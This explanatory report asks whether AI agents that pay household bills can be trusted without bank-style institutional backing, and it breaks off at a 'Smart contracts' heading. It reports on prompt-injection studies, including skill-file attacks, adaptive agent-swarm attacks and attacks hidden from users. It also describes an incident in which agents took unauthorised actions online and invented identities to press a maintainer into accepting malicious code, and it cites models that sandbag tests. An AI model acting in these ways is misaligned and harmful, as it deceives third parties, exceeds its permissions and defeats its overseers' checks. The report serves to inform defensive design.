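# Can an AI agent be trustworthy without the institutional backing that makes banks trusted?

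## What it means to trust a bank, and to trust an AI agent

Most people keep their savings in a bank whose managers they have never met. They know little about its loans, and few could judge its accounts if they read them. They leave their money there anyway because it is backed by a public fund that repays depositors if the bank fails, rules on who bears the loss from a wrong payment, examiners with power to inspect the bank's books, and courts. In this report, institutional backing means any arrangement outside the trusted party that law, the state or an organised private body maintains to prevent, punish or compensate for that party's failures.

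An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes a goal from someone and acts on it with little human involvement. The user is the person the agent acts for and whose money or data it handles. The provider is the firm that builds the agent or runs it for users. AI agents now shop, pay bills and move money, mostly without a bank's backing. Whether it makes sense to rely on them anyway depends partly on law and engineering, and partly on what trust is and what makes it reasonable.

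A household might give an AI agent authority over its 20,000 dollars of savings and its monthly bills for rent, electricity, telephone and car insurance. The savings stay in an ordinary bank account, so the agent can move the money but doesn't hold it. It reads and pays each bill as it arrives, and moves money out of savings when the everyday account runs low. Much of this is clerical, but some of it takes judgement, such as deciding whether an electricity bill at three times the usual amount is a mistake, or whether to pay a builder before the work is done.

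The Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation of this kind as a transfer of authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who answers for the result. It sorts tasks by, among other things, how easily the outcome can be checked and how far it can be undone. An executed financial trade, for example, is harder to take back than a draft email. Most of the household agent's work is close to irreversible, since a payment that reaches a stranger's account may be hard to recover.

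The problem of trusting someone to act for you predates software. Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, studied relationships in which one party, the principal, gives another party property or authority to use on the principal's behalf. Sociologists and economists call this second party an "agent", whether it is a person or a company. The agent controls someone else's property, supplies information that the principal cannot verify, and often holds the money long before anything is due in return. Shapiro notes that a few people keep their cash in a mattress instead. Nearly everyone else hands it over and needs some reason to think that they will get it back.

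### Reliance and trust

Reliance is a broader notion than trust. To rely on something is to plan on the assumption that it will behave a certain way, which a person can do even while doubting it. People rely on chairs, alarm clocks and the weather. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something else, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes a long, unresolved argument over what that is.

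In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) argues that trusting people means relying on their goodwill, which she describes as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Her example is a shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they may rely on the new security guards to frighten off the poisoner, but they no longer trust the people around them. Baier distinguishes trust from other reliance by how people react when they are let down. Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed, but they could not have felt betrayed, because he wasn't walking for their sake.

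If trust requires goodwill, the household is in roughly the same position as Kant's neighbours, since it depends on the regular behaviour of its AI agent as they depended on his. It is at best unknown whether anything in the software amounts to goodwill, so on Baier's account the household relies on the agent but does not trust it.

Another part of Baier's analysis applies to software without assuming goodwill. She describes trust as leaving something valuable in another party's care and allowing them some discretion over how to look after it. The discretion has limits. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it. An AI agent told to pay the bills oversteps in the same way if it moves the 20,000 dollars into a bond fund, even if the fund does well. Baier remarks that normal people pick up the cues to these limits. With software,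 someone has to write the limits down or train the system to recognise them, and doing so is a large part of making an agent fit for the job.

The political scientist Russell Hardin based trust on self-interest rather than goodwill. On his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, one person can trust another who wants their relationship to continue and therefore counts the first person's interests among his own. Hardin called this encapsulated interest. A bank that wants to keep a depositor fits this account well, since it has reason to treat her decently even without goodwill. The account applies poorly to an AI agent, because there is no clear sense in which the software is worse off when a customer leaves. The provider loses the subscription, so Hardin's account shifts the question from whether the agent can be trusted to whether the firm behind it can.

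Encapsulated interest has a known difficulty that matters for providers. The encyclopedia's example is an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes to daydream about them. He wants the relationship to last, but he can keep it going while neglecting their interests in ways they won't notice, so he looks reliable without being trustworthy. Similarly, a provider's self-interest protects users only against neglect they would notice. If its users never compare prices, it could leave a household on an overpriced insurance policy for years without losing the customer.

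Katherine Hawley, a philosopher at St Andrews, left motives out of her account of trust. In her view, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet that commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch and someone else who regularly eats the leftovers. The second person is only relying on the colleague, who wrongs nobody if there are no leftovers one day. If the two had planned tomorrow's lunch together, the colleague would have a commitment and would owe an apology for not meeting it. On this account, trustworthiness requires only that people meet their commitments, for whatever reason.

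Of these accounts, Hawley's is the easiest to apply to software because it doesn't require the trusted party to have feelings. It does require a commitment, and the safer reading is that the provider makes it, through its contract and advertising, and the agent carries it out or fails to. Hawley allows that a role or outside circumstances can confer a commitment, so someone could argue that an agent whose role is to pay the rent is itself committed to paying it. But a shelf also has a function, and Hawley points out that nobody sensibly feels betrayed when one collapses. If the commitments are the provider's, a provider whose terms disclaim every mistake has committed itself to very little, and there is correspondingly little the household can trust it to do.

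The REF's *O'Neill 1*, a case study for Britain's national assessment of universities, summarizes Onora O'Neill's advice to judge first whether others are competent, honest and reliable in the specific matter, and then to place or refuse trust accordingly. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) observes that she might trust her bank with her current account but not with her life savings. The household might likewise let the agent pay a telephone bill but keep the 20,000 dollars out of its reach.

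Her three criteria do not apply equally well to software. A laboratory can seemingly measure competence and reliability by running the agent on thousands of bills. Honesty is harder to measure, and it affects the measurement of the other two. Tomašev and colleagues say that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they also cite experiments in which advanced language models detected that they were being tested or deliberately underperformed on a test. These experiments took place in controlled settings, and they are better evidence that models can do this than that they regularly do. Still, good test results are weaker evidence about such a system than about a calculator.

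### Can anyone trust software, or only rely on it?

The argument that people can only rely on an AI agent, not trust it, starts from betrayal. When an alarm clock fails, its owner may be annoyed, but nobody has let them down. Richard Holton explains the difference through what he calls the participant stance. On his account, trusting someone means treating them as a person who is responsible for what they do, and being ready to feel betrayed by them. An AI agent that sends the rent to the wrong landlord cannot owe the tenant an apology in any satisfying way, and nobody can shame or sue it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that most philosophers would accept talk of trust in robots only where it shares important features with trust between people.

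Several other theories of trust are less demanding. Some treat trust as just a judgement that the risk of relying on someone is low, which could apply to a machine. Paul Faulkner separates predictive trust, which is relying on others and believing they will do what they are relied on to do, from affective trust, which adds the expectation that they ought to do it and will do it for that reason. The household can have predictive trust in its agent. Karen Jones held in 1996 that only things with wills are proper objects of trust, but she also wrote that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", and she interpreted "will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies.

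One theory holds that trustworthy parties respond to the fact that someone is counting on them, and it is hard to apply to an AI agent. Suppose the household tells its agent that the savings are for a child's operation, and the agent declines a risky transfer and gives that as the reason. It has behaved as a person who responds to trust would. Some will say that responsiveness consists in behaving this way, and others that the system produced the right output without finding any reason compelling. They disagree about the nature of the software's states, so looking at its payment record won't settle the question.

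Even if affective trust in an agent makes no sense, it may still be reasonable for the household to rely on the agent, just as it is reasonable to rely on a lift. The household would, however, have to direct its complaints to the provider, which can make promises, hold money and appear in court, and which has a will on Jones's generous reading. So the household can rely on the agent and, separately, trust or distrust the provider. The same separation makes it possible to transfer a banking institution to AI agents, usually by placing on the provider the duty that the law now places on the bank.

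### Trustworthiness, assurance and two bankers

A party is trustworthy if it is competent and committed to do what others rely on it to do. An AI agent's commitment may have to come from its design and its provider's undertakings. Trust is the attitude of those who rely on the party, and it often doesn't match the party's trustworthiness. In Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill warns that polls of public attitudes give no useful evidence about trustworthiness, because people are often suspicious of those who deserve better. A survey showing that users like their AI agents would therefore be little evidence that the agents pay bills correctly.

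Assurance is a reason to rely on someone that does not depend on that party's character, such as a third party's guarantee of repayment. O'Neill writes, "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." Sociologists tend to describe the same facts in the opposite way, as institutions producing trust. *Trust in banks* (Butzbach, 2014) reports Lynne Zucker's 1986 argument that personal bases for trust were eroding in the nineteenth-century United States and that institutions, including banks, restored trust in an impersonal form. *Trust and Institutions* (Bachmann and Inkpen, 2007), which builds on her work, defines this institution-based trust as trust in another party, not in the institutions themselves. People form it because institutions make the other party's conduct fairly predictable.

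The two descriptions are compatible if the guarantee is distinguished from the attitude. A guarantee gives people assurance, which often leads them to feel and act trustingly. Arranging a guarantee does not show distrust, either. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, parents who buy extra insurance before lending a teenager the car may trust the teenager as much as before. Zucker's account implies that strangers could come to deal confidently with AI agents that nobody understands, provided that suitable institutions surrounded the agents, because people already deal with banks this way.

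Two invented bankers show how far assurance and trustworthiness can separate.

Suppose a dishonest banker steals a household's 20,000-dollar deposit and records loans to invented borrowers to hide the theft. When the bank collapses, deposit insurance repays the household in full within days. The household had excellent reasons to expect its money back, but none of them had anything to do with the banker.

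The honest banker works where no deposit insurance exists. She lends carefully, keeps accurate books and explains the risks to anyone who asks. Then a flood that no prudent lender would have planned for ruins most of her borrowers, and the bank goes bankrupt. Depositors recover 40 cents on the dollar, so the household gets back 8,000 of its 20,000 dollars. In many real failures, a competent banker would have spread her loans more widely, but even a competent banker cannot survive every disaster. This banker was trustworthy even though her depositors had no assurance of getting their money back.

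A household that cares only about its savings should prefer the crook, if it knows about the insurance. That is uncomfortable for two reasons. First, the insurer still bears the loss, and insured depositors have little reason to ask what kind of person runs the bank. Second, repayment restores only what money can replace. If an AI agent misses the rent and the household loses its flat, a refund of the rent arrives too late to matter much. If the agent passes the family's medical bills to a stranger, nobody can make them private again. Assurance by compensation works best for the 20,000 dollars and noticeably worse for the monthly bills, although the bills involve smaller sums.

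Both bankers have counterparts among AI agents. A carelessly built agent might send 1,900 dollars to a fraudster, but its provider might refund the user the same afternoon. A careful start-up might build a far better agent that makes one rare mistake in the week the company runs out of money and can't refund the user.

### What backing does

Shapiro lists the devices that societies use to control representatives who are strangers: procedural norms, restrictions on who may enter a trade, policing, specialist overseers, and arrangements that resemble insurance. Such devices serve five purposes for the person who has entrusted something to a representative.

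- They prevent failures, by keeping unfit parties out of the business and forbidding conduct that tends to end badly.
- They detect failures that the customer could not have seen, through inspection, audit and compulsory records.
- They compel a party that will not act on its own to do what it owes, such as stopping a practice or handing over money.
- They compensate the customer for the loss when prevention has not worked.
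- They decide disputes, by giving someone whom neither side controls the authority to settle what happened and who owes what.

An institution may do one of these jobs well and another hardly at all. In the case of the dishonest banker, prevention failed, detection came too late and compensation worked perfectly. The last job, deciding disputes, is easy to overlook. Suppose the household says that it never approved a 1,900-dollar payment to a builder, but the provider's log contains an instruction that reads like approval. Someone with authority has to decide which account is right before the household can be compensated or anyone can be compelled to pay.

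Much of this institutional backing works without anyone invoking it. Bachmann and Inkpen, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, argue that contract law helps a business relationship most when it stays in the background and both sides are only vaguely aware that sanctions exist. A lawsuit is slow and expensive and may end the relationship. It is therefore hard to measure how much the backing contributes to trust, since a customer who has never made a claim against her bank may still trust it because of the institutions that would have heard one.

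Shapiro's main finding is that the guardians of trust are themselves trusted strangers with their own opportunities for abuse, so a society that responds to betrayal by adding guardians also adds people who can betray it. O'Neill agrees that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer. An insured depositor depends on the insurer instead of the banker. Similarly, if a second program checked an AI agent's payments, the agent's users would depend on whoever wrote that program.

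### The sceptical argument

The case against giving an AI agent the household's savings and bills runs as follows.

1. Handing over something valuable is reasonable only with good grounds to expect either proper conduct or compensation.
2. For banks, institutions supply most of those grounds.
3. AI agents lack these institutions.
4. No technical device supplies the same grounds.

Therefore, handing valuables to AI agents is not yet reasonable.

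Premise 1 is a conceptual claim about what "reasonable" requires, so counterexamples might refute it but no survey or experiment could. Baier supports a version of it, holding that reasonable trust needs good grounds for confidence in the other's goodwill. She adds that it might be enough to lack good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. On that weaker standard, a household could hand over its savings because nothing about the agent looked suspicious. The standard seems adequate for asking a stranger the way to the station but much too lax for entrusting someone with 20,000 dollars. Trust can also be therapeutic, as when parents lend the car to a teenager who may well abuse the favour, hoping to make him more responsible. A household has no comparable reason to improve its provider's character at its own expense. Premise 1 probably holds when the stakes are large. It requires little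 when they are small, so a household can reasonably try an agent on one telephone bill to see what happens.

The second premise is a factual claim about banks, but nobody has directly measured the "most" in it. It is supported largely by the weakness of the alternatives. Butzbach cites critics of "trust me banking" who point out that outsiders cannot verify what a bank actually holds, so depositors can hardly be relying on their own inspection. He also notes that a depositor's trust always extends to third parties, including the other depositors, who might start a run, and the lender of last resort, the central bank that lends to banks when nobody else will. Still, some of the grounds for trust may lie in the bank's own work. The commentator Chris Skinner, in The Finanser's *Banks exist because trust doesn’t scale*, argues that banks make trust possible among millions of strangers because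 they assess, price and spread risk on their customers' behalf. That is an opinion piece, and depositors still cannot tell whether a bank manages risk well, but it is a fair warning against treating the guarantee behind a bank as the only reason to trust it.

Premise 3 is factual too, but it holds only as long as legislatures and courts leave things as they are. If a parliament required providers to hold insurance, submit to inspection or refund mistaken payments, the premise would become false to that extent, even if the software stayed the same. The premise is also too simple as it stands, because the household's agent works through a bank account, and some of the account's backing may cover the payments the agent makes. Whether it does has to be checked separately for each institution.

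Premise 4 combines a factual question with a conceptual one. The factual question is what software can prevent or prove, and the answer changes over time. The conceptual question is whether a technical guarantee counts as the same kind of ground for trust as a legal one. The five jobs help with this second question, since a spending limit may prevent a loss but doesn't compensate anyone for a loss that falls under the limit. Tomašev and colleagues challenge the premise most directly. They write that "trustless" delegation becomes possible when a result is easy to verify, because the delegator can check the work without knowing anything about the worker. Paying a known electricity company a known amount by a known date comes close to meeting this condition, but deciding how much of the savings to keep within reach does not.

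One industry view on premise 4 comes from Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels. According to a July 2026 commentary on Mondaq, he told a United Nations summit that older ways of creating trust are failing at scale. He proposed what he called verifiable trust, in which machines can check the rules and several agents must agree before a riskier decision takes effect. The commentator, who spent fifteen years in banking, replies that banks regained much of the confidence they lost in the financial crisis by accepting more capital and closer oversight, while the attempt to do without intermediaries produced cryptocurrencies. The reply shows that reformed institutions can work, but checks like the ones Vogels describes might work too.

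The conclusion does not strictly follow even if we grant all four premises. Institutions supply most of the grounds for relying on banks, but not all of them, and an AI agent might have plenty of the other kinds, such as years of correct payments or published tests by people with no stake in the result. The sceptic must also claim that this evidence alone is not enough to justify relying on an agent to handle 20,000 dollars. That claim is plausible at present, partly because models can behave differently when tested and partly because a provider can replace the model that produced the payment record. It would become less plausible if a provider could show in advance which payments its agent is unable to make.

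## What an agent's own design can guarantee

When a household asks whether its AI agent will pay the right people the right amounts, the provider can answer with a measurement, such as "in our tests the agent paid 99 bills in 100 correctly", or a limit, such as "the agent can't spend more than 500 dollars a month, because the bank will refuse". The measurement is a probability that depends on how the model behaves. The limit holds whatever the model does, as long as the enforcement works.

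Engineers can offer both because an agent has more parts than its model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which a language model plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. The model only produces output. Surrounding software, the "harness", turns that output into actions such as bank transfers, and it can hold an action until a person approves it. Reliability tests measure what the model tends to output. The harness or the bank applies an enforced limit afterwards, to the action the model has requested. A line in the agent's instructions that forbids spending over 500 dollars only changes what the model is likely to output, so it is not an enforced limit.

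### Why a single success rate misleads

If an agent pays each bill correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it pays *k* bills in a row correctly is *p*^*k*. At 99% per bill, the chance of 100 correct payments is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The household in the running example has four bills a month, or 48 a year, so its chance of a year without a mistake is about 62%. By the 69th payment, in the eighteenth month, the agent is more likely than not to have made an error. For a 99% chance of a year without a mistake, its error rate could be no higher than about one in 4,800 payments.

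Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is success across repeated trials. Most tests of AI models measure capability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every repeated try. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

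Some of that fall is just multiplication, since four independent successes at 97% each happen together only 89% of the time. The scores probably understate how models do on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only seed questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The test also used single questions, with no tools or money involved. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than it did on text, which matters to a household that photographs its paper bills.

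The multiplication also assumes that failures are independent, which is often untrue in practice. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, includes a task in which a merchant's customer has returned goods and the agent must work out the credit. Four models attempted it eight times each. In 27 of the 32 attempts, the agent deducted the processing fees from the credit and then charged them again as a separate item. In 23 of those 27, the customer ended up $344.20 short. Each step was plausible, but no agent that made the mistake checked the combined effect of the two steps.

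An agent with a flaw like this could handle every other task perfectly and so have a high average success rate, but that average would not describe any household. A household whose bills never trigger the flaw would do better than *p*^*k* predicts, while one whose bills trigger it every month would get the same wrong payment each time. Running the agent again as a check won't help much, because the second run will probably repeat the error.

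A success rate also treats a payment that arrives a day late as the same size of failure as a $20,000 payment to a stranger. The household cares much more about the second, so it needs to know how much money failures cost as well as how often they happen.

### How many clean trials are enough

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so a provider has to estimate it from trials. The estimate is hardest to interpret when the agent hasn't failed in any trial, since its true failure rate may still be above zero.

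Let *q* be the true failure rate. The chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *q*)^*n*. By convention, the 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which that chance is 5%. Setting (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) ≈ −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is almost exactly −*q*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The upper bound is about 3% after a hundred clean trials and 0.3% after a thousand.

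An agent that does the shopping as well as the bills might make ten payments a day, or 3,650 a year. To claim "under one error a year", its provider needs to show that *q* is below 1 in 3,650. 3/*n* drops to that level at *n* = 10,950, which is three years' worth of payments without a mistake. If the agent makes a single error during the trials, the requirement rises to about 17,300. An agent that averages one error a year still makes at least one in 63% of years, so the claim is weaker than it sounds. Showing a 95% chance of a year without errors would take about 213,000 error-free trials.

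These numbers are large but feasible for software, which can process thousands of invented bills overnight. For the household's 48 bills a year, 144 error-free trials would support a claim of "under one error a year". But the bound applies only to payments like those in the test. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as consistent behaviour within intended operating conditions, and cites a vehicle safety standard that requires engineers to state those conditions and detect when the system has left them. Testing an agent on typed invoices from large utilities doesn't establish how reliably it would handle a builder's handwritten estimate.

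The leading models now do well on payment tests, but the tests are short. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested 12 agent configurations on 80 spending tasks each. Of the 960 runs, 175 failed, and 119 of the failures involved a money error. The two most common errors were paying twice and paying more than the listed price, which each occurred in 55 runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 each completed 79 of the 80 tasks with no money errors.

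When an agent makes no money errors in 80 tasks, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its error rate at about 3.75%. At that rate, a household with 48 bills a year would expect almost two money errors annually. The true rate may be far lower, but 80 tasks are too few to tell.

A provider can also replace the model, and then the clean trials were run on software that is no longer in use. On the 26 tasks in *Agent Money Benchmark* that involved traps, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded on 20 and its successor, Fable 5.2, on 25. No one could have told from the old version's record whether the update would make the agent better or worse. A provider that updates its model every two months would therefore have to run its 10,950 trials six times a year. Changes to the harness or the agent's standing instructions raise the same problem, and users may never hear about them.

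### Why the arithmetic fails against an adversary

The rule of three applies only if future payments are random draws from the same pool as the test payments. A fraudster instead looks for an input that works and sends it to as many agents as he can. An agent that fails on only one in a million ordinary bills could still fail on every bill he sends.

His main tool against AI agents is prompt injection, which means planting text in material that an agent reads so that the agent follows an outsider's instructions. To pay the household's bills, its agent has to read text written by strangers. The model receives both the user's instructions and the stranger's text as words, and has to tell from training and context which to obey.

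*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) shows that a model's clean record in one setting can mislead about its safety in another. None of 140 hand-written, multi-step attacks succeeded against browser agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at 2.60% (two-sided 95% interval). Yet when the same models worked as coding agents, hand-written attacks hidden in the "skill" files they load succeeded up to 100% of the time. Saban concludes that developers had hardened the models for the browser, where most attacks had come from.

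An agent that resists every attack in a test can still fail the same test against a stronger attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in 100 invented scenarios. In each scenario, the attacker, a group of 16 AI agents, tried to make the tested agent take a specific action unrelated to its task. The group could make up to 320 attempts per scenario and learn from the results. When three weaker models played the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios through the first 150 attempts. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it resisted in 87 scenarios through 150 attempts and in 66 through all 320. Three leading open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, each resisted the same attacker in only one scenario.

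A provider that had seen only the weaker attackers could have correctly calculated an upper bound of 3% for them, but the stronger attacker broke through in 13% of scenarios with the same number of tries.

These are not rates of real fraud, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model and chose mostly harmless target actions to test only whether a model follows instructions it should ignore. The attacker also had hundreds of tries, with feedback on each. Someone who posts a false bill to a household usually gets one try, though he can subscribe to the same agent and practise on his own copy first.

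Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, showed that repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed, VentureBeat reported. All 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. But when the model operated a graphical screen without extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate without safeguards would have passed 99% by the 24th. Attacks evidently failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded early in others. The same clustering makes a single success rate a poor guide to ordinary errors.

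Users can't count on noticing an attack afterwards. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which most attacks counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final message gave no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Kurakin and colleagues report that recent Gemini models and some Claude versions fall for fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition's arena. But a household that reads only its agent's monthly summary would not catch an attack hidden this way.

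A seller can also steer an agent without breaking any rule. *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of shopping agents, moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the search results and changed nothing else. Agents bought the product in none of 60 runs before the move and in 48 of 60 after it. They had already looked at it in 45 of the runs before the move, so greater visibility explains only a little of the change. All 48 purchases met the user's stated requirements, so a test that checked only those requirements would have counted them as successes.

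### When the agent itself oversteps

An agent can fail even when no fraudster or seller is involved. *Incident Report*, which Britain's AI Security Institute released in August 2026, describes a test in which agents built on seven models had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, the institute found agents taking unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

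The rate of 10 runs in 122, about 8%, is not a good estimate of how often household agents would do something similar. The institute had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the filters that block cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. The institute doesn't yet know how far the agents treated the targets as real.

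This matters to a household because the agents deceived people without being told to. They were pursuing a difficult goal, and deception was one of the ways they found to pursue it. The institute hadn't told them not to deceive people because it had assumed that the models' training made such an instruction unnecessary. It concludes in its report that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

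### Spending caps and separate accounts

*APort Vault* (2026) compares the two ways of stopping a bad transfer: the model can refuse to request it, or a check between the model and the payment tool can block it. The attacks came from a public contest with $6,500 in prizes, in which people made 4,371 attempts to persuade a live AI banking agent to hand over its money. The researchers then replayed the attacks on 14 models, with and without an enforced check. They also wrote the specification for that check, so they have an interest in how it performs. But testing with and without the check is the right design, because it measures the check's effect separately from the model's good behaviour.

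A household with 20,000 dollars can limit how much an agent spends by using two ordinary bank accounts. It keeps the 20,000 dollars in a savings account that the agent can't access, and lets the agent pay only from a bills account with no overdraft. The bank tops the bills account up to 500 dollars on the first of each month. The rent is too large for this account, so the household pays it by standing order. The agent pays the other bills, which are 140 dollars for electricity, 60 for the telephone and 150 for car insurance.

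The agent now can't lose more than 500 dollars of the household's cash in a month, or 2.5% of the savings, whether it succeeds 99% of the time or 9%, and even if a fraudster has taken it over. The protection depends on how the cap works. A cap of 500 dollars per payment would protect little, since forty payments would empty the savings. If the bank added 500 dollars each month instead of topping the balance up to 500, unspent money would build up within the agent's reach. Even with the top-up, a thief who strikes on the last day of one month and the first day of the next gets 1,000 dollars, and one who goes unnoticed for a year gets 6,000.

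| Event | What happens under the 500-dollar monthly cap |
|---|---|
| A forged invoice asks for 1,900 dollars | The bank refuses the payment |
| A forged invoice asks for 450 dollars at the start of the month | The payment goes through, and the real bills then fail |
| The agent pays the electricity bill twice | Both payments go through |
| The agent renews the insurance at 150 dollars when the same cover costs 90 | The payment goes through every month |
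| The agent signs a two-year telephone contract at 60 dollars a month | Each payment fits, but the household owes 1,440 dollars |
| A cold winter triples the electricity bill to 420 dollars | The agent can't pay all three bills, and the car insurance may lapse |

In the last case the agent has done nothing wrong, and the cap causes the failure. If an uninsured driver then has an accident, the loss could be many times the 500 dollars at stake. So limiting how much money leaves the account does not limit the harm. The cap also doesn't restrict what the agent does with the family's private data.

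The household could add a list of approved payees. This would stop the forged 450-dollar invoice if it came from a stranger, but it would also stop payment to a new plumber on the night a pipe bursts. Such limits work by removing the discretion that Baier considered part of trust. They are much better suited to paying the telephone bill, which requires almost no discretion, than to deciding whether to pay a builder in advance.

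The cap constrains both the model and the provider if the bank enforces it. If the provider enforces it in the harness, it constrains only the model, because the provider's engineers can change the cap or get it wrong. Either way, the agent must be unable to raise its own cap, borrow, or open another account in the household's name.

### Credentials that expire

An agent needs a way to show the bank that it may act for the user. The crudest way is to use the user's own password, which lets the agent do everything the user can. A better way is a task-scoped credential, a digital token that the bank issues for a narrow purpose, such as paying one electricity company up to 200 dollars before Friday. The user can revoke it without changing the password or closing the account. Banks in Britain already offer something close to this through variable recurring payments, where the customer and the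 bank agree a maximum for each payment and each period, and the customer can cancel at any time.

When the agent presents the token, the bank can verify that it issued the token, that the payment falls within its scope and that nobody has revoked it, but not why the agent is asking. An agent misled by a prompt injection still presents a genuine token in the normal way. A thief who copies one of the simplest tokens can use it too, although tying the token to a secret key on one device makes that harder. Revoking a token stops future payments but doesn't recover money already sent.

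### Signed mandates and the card networks

A token shows that the agent has permission, but it may not show what the user agreed to. A signed mandate is meant to record that agreement. The user's device signs it digitally with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the mandate was signed with that private key and hasn't been altered since.

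Google published the best-known design, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 with more than sixty partner organisations. If the user is present, she signs a "cart mandate" that fixes the items and the price. If the agent will buy something while she is away, she signs an "intent mandate" in advance with conditions such as a price ceiling and a deadline. The card network and the bank also receive a separate record showing that an agent took part in the payment.

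The card networks have concentrated on showing that an agent is recognised. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website so the shop can tell it from an anonymous bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a registered agent. The network can cancel this token without cancelling the card.

A shop that checks a cart mandate can confirm that the user's key approved this purchase at this price, but not that the user read what she signed or was the one holding the phone. An intent mandate proves less, because the user signed conditions and the agent chose the purchase. The inferior product in the sponsored slot would satisfy a mandate that listed the user's requirements and a maximum price. An electricity bill that the agent pays twice might also satisfy one, unless the mandate or the bank's software limits the bill's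 reference number to one payment. Visa's signature shows which agent sent a request, but an approved agent influenced by a fraudster still signs correctly.

Mandates are most useful in a dispute, such as the one over whether the household had approved a 1,900-dollar payment to a builder. A cart mandate for that sum would nearly settle the dispute. If the system required a cart mandate, the lack of one would nearly settle it too. With an intent mandate to "pay for the repairs, up to 2,000 dollars", the parties would instead argue about whether the work counted as repairs.

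### Attestation and proofs of computation

Test results apply only to the version of an agent that was tested, and users normally have to take the provider's word that they are getting that version. Hardware attestation offers some evidence. The provider runs the agent in a protected part of a processor that contains a secret key from the chip's manufacturer. As the software loads, the chip computes and signs a short fingerprint of it. Anyone can then compare this fingerprint with that of the version that passed the tests.

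The signature shows that a genuine chip loaded exactly that software, as long as the manufacturer's key has stayed secret. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that can extract such keys from current processors using physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000. Physical access is hard for an outsider to get, but a provider that owns its servers already has it, and the attestation is meant to check the provider.

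A zero-knowledge proof can establish something similar without relying on a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a sealed fingerprint of the model's internal numbers. With each output, it supplies a short mathematical proof that a model with those numbers produces that output from a given input. The user's software can check the proof without seeing the model, which the provider may want to keep secret. The main obstacle is the computation needed to produce each proof. A 2024 research system called zkLLM needed up to fifteen minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion internal numbers. The models that lead the payment tests are much larger, and an agent may need dozens of runs to pay a single bill.

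Both techniques show which model ran. If the agent is deceived by a forged invoice and pays 450 dollars to a thief, the attestation and the proof will both be valid, because the approved model did read that invoice and decide to pay it. A proof that a given model ran does not show that its choice was good. It also does not show that the invoice was genuine, because the proof takes the input as given.

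If 10,950 clean trials support a claim about one version of an agent, attestation can show that a household is using that version today, so long as the fingerprint covers the harness and standing instructions as well as the model. The user's software could refuse to release any money when the fingerprint changes. Zero-knowledge proofs may be useful sooner for simpler statements. A provider could prove that the month's payments totaled less than 500 dollars and all went to approved payees, without revealing the bills, and that takes far less computation than proving how a language model reached its decision.

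### Smart contracts

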